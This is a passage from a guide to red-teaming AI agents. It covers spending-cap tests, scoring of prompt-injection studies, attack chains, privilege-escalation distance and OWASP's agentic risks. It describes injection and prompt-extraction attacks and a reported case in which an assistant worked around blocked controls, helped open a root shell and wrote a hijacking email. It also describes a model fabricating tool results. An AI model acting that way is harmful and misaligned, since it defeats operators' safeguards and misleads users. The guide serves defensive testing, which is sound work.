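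Suppose a stranger tries 100 times an hour for 24 hours to prolong the refund assistant's runs. In the tests, 40% of attempts led to a 50-step run costing $10.20, and the rest led to an ordinary ten-step run costing $0.44.

- Expected cost per attempt: 0.4 × $10.20 + 0.6 × $0.44 = $4.34
- Attempts in a day: 2,400
- Expected spending in a day: about $10,430

The table shows how this changes when the shop adds one limit at a time.

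| Limit | Attacker's expected spending in a day | Effect on other customers |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10,430 | None, unless the provider slows the account |
| 15 steps per run | $1,560 | Very long requests go to staff |
| $200 a day for the whole shop | $200 | They lose the assistant for most of the day |
| $2 a day for each customer | $2 for each account the attacker uses | Heavy users have to wait or contact staff |

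Without a cap, the estimated bill depends heavily on the assumed attacker. If every attempt succeeded, the bill would be $24,480. With the caching discount, the expected bill would be about $1,490. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average. A working $200 cap makes these assumptions much less important, because no attacker can spend more than that.

None of these figures covers a stolen key. Limits built into the assistant don't apply to someone who calls the provider directly, so the shop also needs a cap on its account with the provider.

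### How a shared cap can shut out everyone else

A shared cap limits the bill, but it also lets an attacker cause an outage by using up the budget. In the example, the attacker would use up the shop's $200 in about 46 attempts, which would take less than half an hour. Every other customer would then lose the assistant until the next day. This may be what the attacker wants, and it costs them almost nothing.

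A spending limit per customer prevents one account from using up the shop's $200 budget. With a daily limit of $2, enough for about four ordinary refunds, an attacker would need 100 accounts. Accounts may be free to create, so the shop could reserve $150 of the budget for customers with a paid order. New accounts could then use up only the other $50, however many the attacker created.

The shop still needs the shared cap, because the per-customer limits alone would allow 10,000 fake accounts to spend $20,000. It also needs a plan for when a limit takes effect. Sending customers to a contact form is better than leaving them with an assistant that has stopped replying.

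### Checking the limits and stopping a run

The tester can set every cap in the copy to a small fraction of its real value. The test then runs the same code and stays within its own spending cap.

| Control | What the tester does | Result that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per request | Sends an oversized message, then starts a run that would take 50 steps | The software rejects the message and stops the run at the agreed step |
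| Limit per user | Uses up customer A's allowance, then logs in as customer B | A has to stop and B can continue |
| Limit per key | Takes a test key to another machine and spends past its cap | The provider refuses further calls |
| Limit per day | Spends through two keys, keeping each below its own cap | Both stop when the account reaches its total |
| Simultaneous runs | Starts 20 long runs just before the shop reaches its cap | Spending stays within the agreed margin |
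| Alerts | Makes a few tiny calls from a new address, then a sudden burst | A named person receives a warning about each |
| Stop control | Starts an endless run and asks staff to end it | New calls and charges stop within the agreed time |

Simultaneous runs need their own test because some software adds up the cost only after a run finishes. With real values, 20 runs of $10.20 each could take the shop as much as $204 over its cap. The software can prevent this by reserving the maximum cost of each call before making the call.

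Alerts based only on total spending can miss the start of a theft. Help Net Security reports that one group checked stolen keys with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts. The first call from an unfamiliar address, or to a model the shop never uses, is a better warning. METR has since started monitoring its keys for unusual use.

For the stop control, Dehghantanha and Homayoun define time-to-contain as the time from the start of an incident until an operator or automatic switch contains it. They recommend running regular drills with a harmless endless loop and reporting the slowest results as well as the median. The tester checks the provider's records after each drill, because a run can disappear from the staff's screen while a background process keeps making calls.

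In the worst case above, the refund assistant costs $1,020 an hour, so the shop loses $170 if staff contain the attack in ten minutes and $10,200 if nobody notices for ten hours. A ten-hour delay is plausible when the owner relies on the provider's billing page. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a post on Google's developer forum, someone from a small Brazilian tyre shop writes that billing data took ten hours to appear and that an automatic alert arrived two hours after the attack. Nobody has verified the account, but a ten-hour delay would have hidden all of the eight-hour theft that Google's researchers described.

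The shop should therefore count tokens as each call happens, multiply them by the provider's prices, and use the bill only as a later check. To measure the delay, the tester spends a known amount, such as $5, and notes when it appears in the shop's own count, on the provider's usage page and on the bill. The tester also exceeds the budget set with the provider to see whether the provider blocks further calls or only sends an email.

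## Counting the results: one set of attacks on five models and two frameworks

By the end of the fourth stage, the tester has records of hundreds of runs. The owner wants a few numbers from them that show, for example, how often attacks succeed or whether the new version of the assistant is safer than the old one. A small test often can't support such numbers, and the rules for counting can affect a result as much as the agent's behaviour does.

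In *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, Nguyen and Husain (2025) ran 13 attack scenarios against five models on two agent frameworks. The models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current products. But the paper gives the outcome of all 130 cases, so readers can check the reasoning behind its conclusions.

### The university assistant and its 130 cases

The researchers built an assistant for a university's student services. One agent routed requests to six specialist agents, which handled matters such as course planning, fees and enrolment. The specialists could use tools to read a database of invented students, search the web and run Python code in a container.

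The researchers built this system twice, once in AutoGen and once in CrewAI. In AutoGen, an agent hands the whole conversation to a specialist, which takes over until it finishes or passes the conversation on. In CrewAI, the routing agent stays in charge, gives the specialists tasks and collects their answers. Both versions answered ordinary questions correctly before the attacks began.

The table groups the attacks by kind and counts successes across the five models.

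| What the attack tried to do | Scenarios | Successes on AutoGen | Successes on CrewAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get agents to reveal their colleagues, instructions or tools | 7 | 19 of 35 | 28 of 35 |
| Make the agent contact an internal address or an attacker's server | 3 | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Search files for secrets | 1 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Inject a database command | 1 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Get a student's record by giving an ID number | 1 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
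| All | 13 | 31 of 65 | 45 of 65 |

According to the paper's conclusion, attacks using forbidden addresses succeeded about 60% of the time in both frameworks, but the paper's list of cases shows 60% for CrewAI and 40% for AutoGen.

The next table shows how many attacks each model rejected.

| Model | AutoGen | CrewAI | Both | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 8 of 13 | 4 of 13 | 12 of 26 | 46.2% |
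| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 11 of 26 | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o | 6 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 11 of 26 | 42.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 of 13 | 4 of 13 | 10 of 26 | 38.5% |
| Grok 2 | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 | 10 of 26 | 38.5% |
| All | 34 of 65 (52.3%) | 20 of 65 (30.8%) | 54 of 130 | 41.5% |

### What the paper counts as a refusal

Nguyen and Husain classed each outcome as a "success" or "rejected". An attack was a "success" if the agent carried out at least part of the malicious instruction, or tried to and an outside safeguard stopped it. "Rejected" covers open refusals, as well as cases where agents claimed they lacked the ability or made no progress. Nova Pro sometimes passed the request between agents in a loop, which raised its refusal rate.

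The researchers also sorted the responses into six kinds of defensive behaviour. Agents warned of a security threat, cited privacy, claimed they couldn't do the task, got stuck in loops, made up a result, or had a tool call blocked by the framework. Treating a blocked call as a defence conflicts with the scoring rule, which counts a blocked attempt as a success for the attacker.

Made-up results are harder to count. On CrewAI, Grok 2 produced a web page supposedly from an internal address that didn't exist. When an attack told it to search files for secrets, it returned an encoded string that decodes to "Hello world!". The paper describes this as a possible form of passive defence, but counts both cases as successful attacks. If they were counted as failed attacks, Grok 2 on CrewAI would have rejected four attacks, the same as Claude and Nova Pro. The paper's most striking result, that this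 combination rejected only two of 13 attacks, therefore depends on counting two actions that never happened as successful attacks.

In another case, Grok 2 wrote and ran code that tried to fetch credentials from Google Cloud's internal service. The network errors are good evidence that the attempt was real. The researchers say it would have succeeded on Google's cloud, but they tested it elsewhere, so they showed only an attempted theft.

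The request for a student's record is also hard to score, because whether the agent should have answered depends on who was asking. The paper calls it a baseline test that asks for legitimate data, yet counts an answer as a successful attack.

A tester can avoid most of these problems by separately scoring the reply, the trace and the records outside the model, as in stage two. Counting refusals is a poor substitute, especially for indirect injection, because a good agent ignores the injected instructions without refusing anything. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that tested 19 models, found that they rarely refused explicitly.

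### What 13 cases can support

Grok 2 on CrewAI rejected two of 13 attacks, or 15.4%. A 95% interval gives the range of true rates that fit such a result reasonably well. Wilson's method, which suits small samples, calculates it as

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96. For two refusals in 13, the interval runs from about 4% to 42%. The simpler formula in many textbooks gives −4% to 35%, and a refusal rate can't be negative.

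The ranking of the models has little support either. Nova Pro came first with 12 refusals in 26 and Claude came last with ten, a difference of two cases. Their intervals overlap, at 29% to 65% for Nova Pro and 22% to 57% for Claude. The paper's advice that Nova Pro, Gemini and GPT-4o refuse more reliably than Claude or Grok 2 goes well beyond this evidence.

The difference between frameworks is harder to attribute to chance. Each model faced each attack on both frameworks, which gives 65 pairs of results. The outcome was the same in 51 pairs, and in the other 14 the attack succeeded on CrewAI but not on AutoGen. If each of the 14 differences were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all of them going the same way would be about 1 in 8,000. That calculation assumes the differences are independent, which they may not be, because ten of them came from Grok 2 and Nova Pro.

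The gap probably isn't due to chance, but the framework may not have caused it. Nguyen and Husain suggest that AutoGen's explicit handovers give the model more opportunities to refuse, and that its specialists can recognise an attack because they see the whole conversation, but they didn't test either idea. They also worded 11 of the 13 attacks differently for the two frameworks, which could explain some or all of the gap. In one scenario, the CrewAI prompt told the routing agent to answer for itself, while the AutoGen prompt told it to pass the task to a specialist.

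The intervals are also too narrow because they are calculated as if the 13 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, when in seven of them the attacker asks for much the same thing. As in stage one, many successes may come from few techniques. Running the same 13 attacks 100 times each would show how reliably they work, but nothing about other kinds of attack.

### Unsafe actions and policy adherence

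Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose two measures of an agent's actions. The unsafe action rate (UAR) is the share of scenarios in which the agent took at least one forbidden action. The policy adherence rate (PAR) is the share of all its actions that the rules allowed.

- UAR = scenarios with a forbidden action ÷ all scenarios
- PAR = allowed actions ÷ all actions

Suppose the tester runs three scenarios against the refund assistant and gets this trace.

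| Scenario | Tool calls | Forbidden calls |
|---|---|---|
| A customer honestly asks for £40 | Look up order, search policy, refund £40, send email | None |
| A planted ticket tells the assistant to pay double | Look up order, search tickets, refund £180 without approval, send email | The refund |
| A customer demands £5,000 | Look up order, search policy, then refuse | None |

One of the three scenarios contains a forbidden action, so the UAR is 33%. Nine of the ten calls were allowed, so the PAR is 90%. An owner who saw only the PAR might think the assistant was nearly safe.

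The rates also respond to different changes. If the assistant looked up each order ten more times, the PAR would rise to 39 out of 40, or 97.5%, though the shop would lose the same amount of money. If it paid the forbidden refund five times instead of once, the PAR would fall to 64% and the UAR would stay at 33%. The PAR is guaranteed to equal 1 − UAR only when each scenario contains exactly one action. If an agent refuses every request without calling a tool, its UAR is zero and its PAR is undefined because there are no actions to divide by.

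The UAR is usually the better main figure because one forbidden payment can be enough to cause harm. The PAR can help show how far an agent goes after an attack succeeds. Including honest scenarios lowers the UAR. It would be 50% here for the two attacks alone, so the tester should report honest and hostile scenarios separately.

### More than one attempt

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so

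P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose attempts succeed 10% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half. The average success rate is 5%, and the formula predicts a success in 99% of scenarios after 100 attempts. The true figure is 50%, because more attempts don't help in the other half. Something like this probably happened in the earlier tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The first-attempt success rate was 17.8%, which would make success practically certain within 200 independent attempts, but the measured figure was 78.6%.

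The formula can also be wrong in the other direction if an attacker learns from failures, because later attempts are then better than earlier ones. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured this on 1,024 web tasks, starting with an existing injection and revising it after each failure, for up to 64 attempts in total. The table compares four of the results with the formula's predictions from the first attempt.

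| Target model | First attempt | Formula's prediction for 64 attempts | Measured within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 31% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 93% |

GPT-5.5 looks about four times as resistant as Sonnet 5 on the first attempt, but after 64 attempts it's clearly weaker. The formula also gets their order wrong, so the tester has to measure repeated attempts directly.

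Success rates also depend on whether an attack is a single message or a conversation. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports a test of 15 models by Cisco, which sells security products. Single-message attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 3.6% against Claude Opus 4.6. In conversations of several turns, the rates were 24.7% and 16.2%, which reversed the two models' ranking. Attacks on Amazon's Nova Micro succeeded less often in conversations (30.9%) than as single messages (64.9%). A report that gives a success rate therefore also has to state what counted as one attempt.

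Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest counting a case as a success if any of k runs succeeds. The resulting success rate is closer to what an attacker can achieve, but it means little unless the report also gives k. For the refund assistant, the tester could base k on the shop's limits. If a customer can open 20 chats a day, the owner needs to know the success rate after 20 attempts, and perhaps after the 140 possible in a week.

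### Why 100 trials can't detect a two-point rise

The same paper advises owners to repeat their tests whenever the agent changes. It suggests, for example, running 100 trials for each attack surface and holding back a release if the UAR rises by more than two percentage points on any surface, but these two suggestions don't work together.

Suppose the refund assistant's true UAR is 5% both before and after an update. In 100 trials of each version, the observed rates will often differ by a few points by chance, and the new version will appear more than two points worse about one time in five. If the shop tests four surfaces separately, an unchanged assistant will fail at least one check about 60% of the time.

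The rule also misses real changes. If the update raises the true rate from 5% to 7%, the observed rise will exceed two points only about 44% of the time.

A more reliable comparison needs many more runs. The usual calculation accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real change. These choices give the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for the number of trials per version:

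n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 2,200.

At the earlier price of $0.44 for an ordinary ten-step run, 2,200 trials cost about $970 per surface for each version. A large company could easily pay that before a major release, but a small one probably couldn't justify it every time it edited a prompt.

The release limit also needs rewording. If the true rise is two points, the observed rise will fall below two points about half the time, however many trials the shop runs. With 2,200 trials per version, the shop should investigate a rise of about 1.4 points or more, because a rise that large is unlikely to be chance.

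Pairing reduces the number of runs by giving both versions the same scenarios and comparing the results one by one. Suppose that in 3% of scenarios the assistant was safe before the update but fails after it, and in 1% it failed before but is now safe. The failure rate still rises by two points, but about 780 pairs are enough to detect the rise. The reduction in runs depends on the two versions usually agreeing, which is less likely when results vary a lot from run to run.

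Extra runs help less if they are nearly identical. *INFUSE* recorded 41,824 attack runs, or about 2,200 per model, but produced them by combining 40 tasks with 56 attack scenarios. If one scenario exploits a weakness that appears in every task, it can add 40 successes with the same cause. The formula counts every run as separate evidence, so it would overstate how much the tester had learned.

A test with 100 trials still has a good chance of detecting a large rise in the attack success rate, such as from 5% to about 17% after a developer accidentally removes a rule from the system prompt. The shop could run 100 trials after small edits and the larger test for a new model. If none of the 100 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 3%, and an attacker making 100 independent attempts at that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

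Cisco proposes a similar limit, which would trigger a safety review for any model that gets more than three points worse on the most successful techniques. Its own test averaged only about 97 conversations per model, so chance alone would often push conversation results past a three-point limit.

### Changing one variable at a time

Even a reliable difference is hard to explain if several things changed at once, as in the framework comparison. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents a method, from a study of 14 models, that uses adaptive attacks and isolates one variable at a time. The trade site eSecurity Planet published it on 15 October. Before relying on how such a study ranks models, an owner should check who paid for it and whether its author sells protection against the attacks. Isolating one variable at a time requires less trust in the study, since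 testers can do it with their own agents.

Suppose the shop replaces the assistant's model and adds a filter in the same week, and the attack success rate falls from 20% to 5%. To find the cause, the tester tests four versions: the old assistant, the assistant with only the new model, with only the filter, and with both. The tester needs the last version because the two changes may interfere with each other. All four versions use the same tools, permissions, documents and tasks.

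Adaptive attacks make this harder because the attack text changes with each target. The tester can still keep the attacker's goal, starting material, number of attempts and feedback the same. For example, in one comparison, *Divide and Inject* (2026) tests two attack methods with the same targets, tasks, search budget and scoring. The methods differ only in how they present the malicious instruction.

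It's unfair to compare two versions by replaying attacks that worked on the old one against the new one. The tester kept those attacks because they worked, so almost any change will make some of them fail. A fairer test starts a new search for attacks against each version, with the same budget.

An attacker's training can also bias a comparison between models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results from Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade. Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models, and the report warns readers to be cautious when comparing different models' scores. An attacker trained on one company's models may be better at breaking them, which would make other models look safer than they are.

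### Who decides whether an attack worked?

Dehghantanha and Homayoun say the system under test should never grade itself. Where possible, an ordinary program should decide whether an attack succeeded by checking the tool request, the changed files or the network log. Some tests need a language model as a judge, because a program can't easily determine whether a reply misled a customer. That judge should be separate from the agent, have its own instructions, and not act on anything in the text it scores. Otherwise, an injection that takes control of the agent could also influence the judge.

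People then check a sample of the automatic scores. The paper recommends checking 10–20%, spread across the attack surfaces. When successes are rare, it is better to check every reported success and sample the rest. Suppose the judge marks 20 of 400 runs as successful attacks, and all 20 are real. A person reads 60 of the other 380 and finds two successes that the judge missed. The 380 runs probably contain about 13 missed successes, so the estimated success rate is about 8%, not 5%. An estimate based on two errors is rough, but two errors are enough reason to fix the judge and rescore all the runs.

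Reviewers should label the runs without seeing the judge's score, and two of them should label some of the same runs. If they often disagree, the rule is unclear. Before the test, the tester should write down how to score a blocked call, a partial success or an invented result. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to choose the rule that gives the more impressive number.

### Resetting between runs

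Each run should start from the same state, or one attack can change the result of the next. A note left in memory might make a later attack succeed, so the success rate would be too high. A successful refund might mean the order can't be refunded again, so the next attempt would fail for a reason unrelated to security, and the rate would be too low.

After every run, the tester restores the memory, documents, orders, payments and files, and clears any saved answers. To confirm that the reset works, they periodically run a harmless request and compare its trace with the one recorded at the start. Within a single adaptive attack, the attacker may remember every earlier attempt, but the assistant should remember them if, and only if, the real product would.

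Hosted models can change during a long test. If the old version is tested in March and the new one in April, a difference in results could come from the new version or from a change in the hosted model. Alternating between the versions on the same days avoids most of this problem.

### Severity

A success rate doesn't measure harm. In the university test, 47 of the 76 successes involved agents revealing their instructions, their tools or the other agents in their system. Each counted the same as an attempt to steal cloud credentials. A model that protected its tool list but handed over credentials could have scored better than one that did the opposite.

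The results for *BrowseSafe++* also depend heavily on the attacker's goal. Against Sonnet 5, attacks that aimed only to change an answer succeeded on 40.57% of tasks, while those that aimed to change something in an application succeeded on 7.90%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.43% and 28.52%. The success rate of attacks on applications matters more for agents that can make payments, though a false answer about a medicine could be worse than a changed calendar entry.

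For each finding, the tester reports the worst effect they proved, what access the attacker needed, how many people it could affect and whether anyone could undo it. They list the success rate alongside this rating, because multiplying the two into one score would hide important cases. For example, a £5,000 payment that works once in 100 attempts is serious if attempts are free, while revealing the £100 limit is minor even if it works every time.

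### Retesting after a fix

How many runs a retest needs depends on the fix. If the shop has put the £100 limit into the refund tool's code, repeating the direct calls from stage two will show whether it works, because ordinary code should give the same result each time. If the shop has only reworded the system prompt, one failed attack is very little evidence that the fix works.

The formula for repeated attempts gives the number of runs. Suppose an attack worked 20% of the time before the fix. If the fix had changed nothing, the chance of 14 failures in a row would be 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%, so 14 failures are reasonable evidence that the rate has fallen. For similar evidence, the tester needs 59 failures in a row if the attack worked 5% of the time, and 299 if it worked 1% of the time. These results show that the attack has become less effective, but not that it never works.

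The tester then tries new wordings of the same technique and runs a new adaptive search, since the developers may have blocked only the examples in the report. The tester should keep some attacks hidden from the developers for this purpose. The tester also repeats the honest requests, because an assistant that now refuses every refund would pass all the attack tests. Finally, the shop adds the original attack to the set it runs after every change, in case a later edit brings the flaw back.

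## Attacks that cross the stages, and what the four stages leave out

An attacker can combine weaknesses from several stages in one attack. ZwillGen, a law firm that also tests AI products for clients, described such an attack on a consumer assistant in a July 2026 article on the legal commentary site Mondaq. Its team took lasting control of the assistant's server environment using only the chat window that every customer has.

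### From the chat window to the server

The assistant does everyday jobs for its users and can use their email and calendar. The table lists the steps by kind and shows which stage's question each one answers.

| Step | Stage | How far the testers went | How it might look alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant ran commands that the testers typed into the chat | 2 | Done | A feature, if the commands stay in a private container |
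| It worked around missing permissions and tried several services until it had a route to the outside network | 2 | Done | A missing network rule |
| It helped the testers open a remote command line with full administrator (root) rights | 2 | Done | Serious, but limited to one container |
| The testers removed the safety rules from the text files that held them | 2 and 3 | Done | A wrong file permission |
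| The testers collected tokens, private keys and other credentials | 4 | Collected, with no reported use | Depends on what the keys open |
| The assistant scanned its surroundings and wrote a plan for attacking them | 1 | Scans done, plan not carried out | Only text |
| It wrote an email with hidden instructions meant to hijack another user's assistant | 1, for the assistant that reads it | Written as a proof of concept | Only text |

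Together, the two flaws mean that anyone who can chat with the assistant can remove its safety rules. A developer who received only the first finding could fairly reply that customers want an assistant that can run commands, and the file permission would matter little if no outsider could use the agent's account.

The chain also affects which repairs are worth making. Blocking outgoing traffic, as NVIDIA's red team advises, would have stopped the remote command line, but the testers could probably still have changed the rules through the chat. If the files had been made read-only, someone with root rights could have changed the permission back. The most important rules have to be enforced somewhere the agent's account can't reach.

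The assistant did much of the work itself. Its developers had configured it to act autonomously and be resourceful, so when a control blocked one route, it looked for another. An attacker could ask for the result without the knowledge of network tunnels that this would once have required.

Nobody outside ZwillGen can check this account, because the firm didn't name the product or publish any logs. Some of the article's claims also go beyond the details it reports. The introduction says the testers turned the assistant into a tool for attacking other users, but the article doesn't report that another customer's assistant obeyed the email. The article also introduces some steps with phrases such as "one recent engagement", so the seven steps may not all have happened to the same product.

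ZwillGen rewrote the article on 28 August. The new version, *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026), describes patterns across several assessments but omits the server takeover without explaining why. The firm may have been protecting a client or correcting a mistake. The original is useful for showing how an attack chain works, but it is weak evidence of how common these flaws are in consumer assistants.

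### Looking for chains

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe five routes that they believe account for most observed attacks, though they give no count.

| Route | Stages involved |
|---|---|
| A user's message leads to a harmful tool call | 1 and 2 |
| A web page, file or email leads to a harmful tool call | 1 and 2 |
| One tool prepares something that another tool then uses | 2, and 4 if the second tool is an outside service |
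| A poisoned document changes a later answer or leaks data | 3, and 2 if the agent also acts on it |
| One agent passes an attack to others | None covers the step between agents |

EchoLeak, which began with an email in a searchable mailbox, fits the fourth route.

The tester can find chains in a particular system by writing down what an attacker needs for each finding and what they gain from it. The following three findings for the refund assistant are invented examples.

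| Finding | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation emails show the reference number of the staff approval | One genuine refund above £100 | A real approval number |
| The server accepts tool results sent by the browser | A chat, and knowledge of what a real result looks like | A false approval in the model's context |
| The refund tool checks only that the approval number exists | A real approval number and a request from the assistant | Further refunds above £100 |

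The first finding supplies what the third one needs, and the second helps to get the assistant to make the request, though many testers wouldn't report the first. A customer with one genuine £180 refund could use its approval number to get money for other orders. The tester then has to carry out the whole chain in the test copy, because two findings that seem compatible may not work together. For instance, the shop might delete approval numbers after an hour.

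Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend end-to-end scenarios for this kind of test. Each scenario states what the attacker starts with, what effect they want, which boundary they have to cross, and when the test should stop. The paper claims that such scenarios often reveal faults that separate tests miss, but gives no figures.

Some scenarios should let the agent choose how to reach its goal. ZwillGen's testers give an agent a goal, withhold some of the steps, add a controlled obstacle, and watch whether the agent asks for help, stops, or tries to get around the obstacle. For the refund assistant, the tester could make the refund tool return an error and see whether the assistant tries to run a payment script in its code environment instead.

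Chains are also difficult to grade. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a severity scale based on the worst action in an agent's trace. Because an escalation can be worse than any of its separate actions, an extra rule raises the rating to level six when the actions meet a set condition. Ratings from a panel of language models mostly matched the scale's, but the panel systematically missed escalation chains. An owner who uses a model to rate findings should therefore have a person or an ordinary program check for these chains.

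### Privilege-escalation distance

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also propose a way to measure how close an attacker is to doing serious harm. Privilege-escalation distance (PED) is the fewest steps from untrusted input to a privileged action. The tester draws the system as a graph, with a point for each part and an arrow wherever one part can influence another. If U is the set of untrusted inputs and Π the set of privileged actions,

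PED = the minimum of dist(u, π) over all u in U and π in Π,

where dist(u, π) is the number of arrows on the shortest route from u to π. A higher PED means that more barriers stand in the way.

The tester must first decide which actions are privileged. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) define privilege escalation in agents as actions that exceed the least privilege needed for the user's intended task. Under that definition, a £40 refund is fine for a customer with a broken lamp but an escalation for one who only asked about a delivery date. For simplicity, the privileged action in this example is giving a customer more than £100.

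Suppose the shop has repaired the earlier faults, so that the refund tool refers any refund request above £100 to a member of staff and the code environment has no network connection. An attacker still has two routes.

| Route | Steps |
|---|---|
| Customer's message → model → refund tool → staff approval → payment | 4 |
| Old ticket → search index → model → refund tool → staff approval → payment | 5 |

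The shorter route gives a PED of 4. The shop then adds a tool that sends gift vouchers to unhappy customers, and forgets to limit their value. This creates a third route:

Customer's message → model → voucher tool → voucher.

The PED falls to 3. The refund tool has not changed, so all its tests still pass, but a customer can now get more than £100 without staff approval. Recalculating the PED takes a few minutes, so the owner can do it for every proposed tool and use the result to decide what to test first.

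The PED counts the steps in an attack but doesn't measure how hard each one is. A staff member who approves everything adds as much to the PED as one who checks every payment. If each step of a four-step route works 90% of the time and the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 66% of the time. A three-step route has a lower PED, but if one of its steps works only 1% of the time, the attack can't succeed more often than that.

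*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) provides some evidence that steps differ in this way. It scored the risk from 22 test attacks at different points in an agent called AIRA. The average score usually fell as an attack moved through the system, which supports the idea that extra steps help. But the scores differed between attacks, and most direct attempts to get unsafe content scored high.

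The PED also reflects only the shortest route, so ten more three-step routes would leave it at 3. It doesn't measure severity, so a £101 voucher and an emptied bank account count the same unless the tester calculates a separate PED for each kind of harm. It also depends on how the tester draws the graph. Splitting the model into a planner and a writer in the graph can raise the PED by one even though the system hasn't changed. Comparisons between versions are fair only if the tester draws both graphs the same way.

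The hardest problem is that the graph may be incomplete. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat it as fixed for each deployment, but ZwillGen's consumer assistant installed tools and found network routes that its developers presumably hadn't planned. The tester should therefore add arrows for any influence that appears in the traces, even if it isn't in the design documents.

Sophos, a security company, describes the "Agents Rule of Two", under which an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change things outside itself. The rule extends Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", which covers agents that can read private data, process untrusted content and communicate externally. The refund assistant breaks the rule because it reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and pays their refunds. It needs all three to do its job, so the shop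 has to rely on limits in the tools and on staff approval. The rule doesn't count steps. It gives a quick warning about a new design, whereas the PED can show which change made an existing design worse.

### OWASP's ten risks for agents

Another way to look for gaps is to compare the stages with the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) released in December 2025 and Milliman used to sort its findings. More than 100 people contributed to the list over more than a year, and the reviewers included representatives of NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. The list is therefore mainly expert opinion, although OWASP gives real incidents as examples.

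OWASP has a separate list for language model applications. Its latest edition weighted votes at 75% and data from 6,639 recorded incidents at 25%, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). The project leads say that a model's risks move to the agentic list once the model has tools, memory and consequences beyond its own output. The descriptions in the table below are based on TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* and OWASP's own examples.

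| OWASP's risk | What it means | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal hijack | Malicious content changes the agent's goal or decisions | 1, and 3 if the content is in a store |
| 2. Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | 2, and 4 if it runs up costs |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent reuses, extends or leaks access it has inherited | 2 and 4 |
| 4. Supply chain | Someone compromises a tool, prompt, plugin or agent from outside | Partly 2 |
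| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent runs unsafe code without proper isolation | 2 |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | Planted data changes later behaviour | 3 |
| 7. Insecure communication between agents | An attacker forges or alters messages | None |
| 8. Cascading failures | One agent's error spreads to others | None |
| 9. Exploiting human trust | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent | Partly 2 |
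| 10. Rogue agents | The agent hides its actions or pursues its own course | Partly 1 and 2 |

Five of the ten entries on OWASP's agentic list fit the four stages well, three fit partly, and two don't fit. The stages also cover problems that have no entry of their own on the list, such as running costs and ordinary API flaws. The McKinsey database flaw, for example, didn't depend on agent behaviour.

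### Messages between agents and failures that spread

Suppose the shop adds a warehouse agent that inspects returned goods and notifies the refund assistant when an item has arrived. Both agents could pass all four stages, and a customer might still get a refund for a kettle they never sent back. The weakness would be in how the refund assistant checks whether a message comes from the warehouse.

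To test this, the tester sends a false message from an unauthorised account, replays a genuine message from last week, and changes the order number in another genuine message. The refund assistant should reject all three. The tester also hides a harmless instruction in the note inside a returned parcel and checks whether the warehouse agent passes it on. A signature wouldn't stop this, because the message does come from the warehouse agent. The refund assistant should accept only a few fixed fields, such as an order number and a condition code, and check the order itself.

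The tester then checks whether an agent with ordinary rights can be manipulated into using an administrator's tools. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) describes OWASP's criteria for choosing a testing firm, which include the ability to test for this. The criteria also include tests that follow stored information across sessions and between agents. A firm that resets everything after each message would miss an attack that starts with one agent and finishes later with another.

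The evidence here is thinner than for the other stages. Dehghantanha and Homayoun report that peer-reviewed work supports most of their findings about attacks on tools and retrieval, but that the evidence for defences against attacks across several agents comes largely from preprints. In early experiments, malicious messages spread between agents. A "vaccination" defence gave some protection but made the agents somewhat worse at their normal work.

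A failure can also spread without an attacker. If the warehouse agent misreads a label and reports that all kettles of one model are faulty, the refund assistant may pay customers, a stock agent may withdraw the kettle from sale, and a purchasing agent may order replacements, each following its own rules.

According to a third-party summary, the Cloud Security Alliance's August 2025 *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)* suggests planting a made-up result at an early step and tracing it through the later ones. In the test copy, the tester reports one false fault, counts the actions that follow, and records what stops them. The guide also recommends using a deliberately compromised agent's credentials to see which connected systems it can reach. Both tests need a shared reference number in every agent's trace so that the tester can connect the purchasing agent's order to the warehouse agent's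 mistake.

### Compromised suppliers

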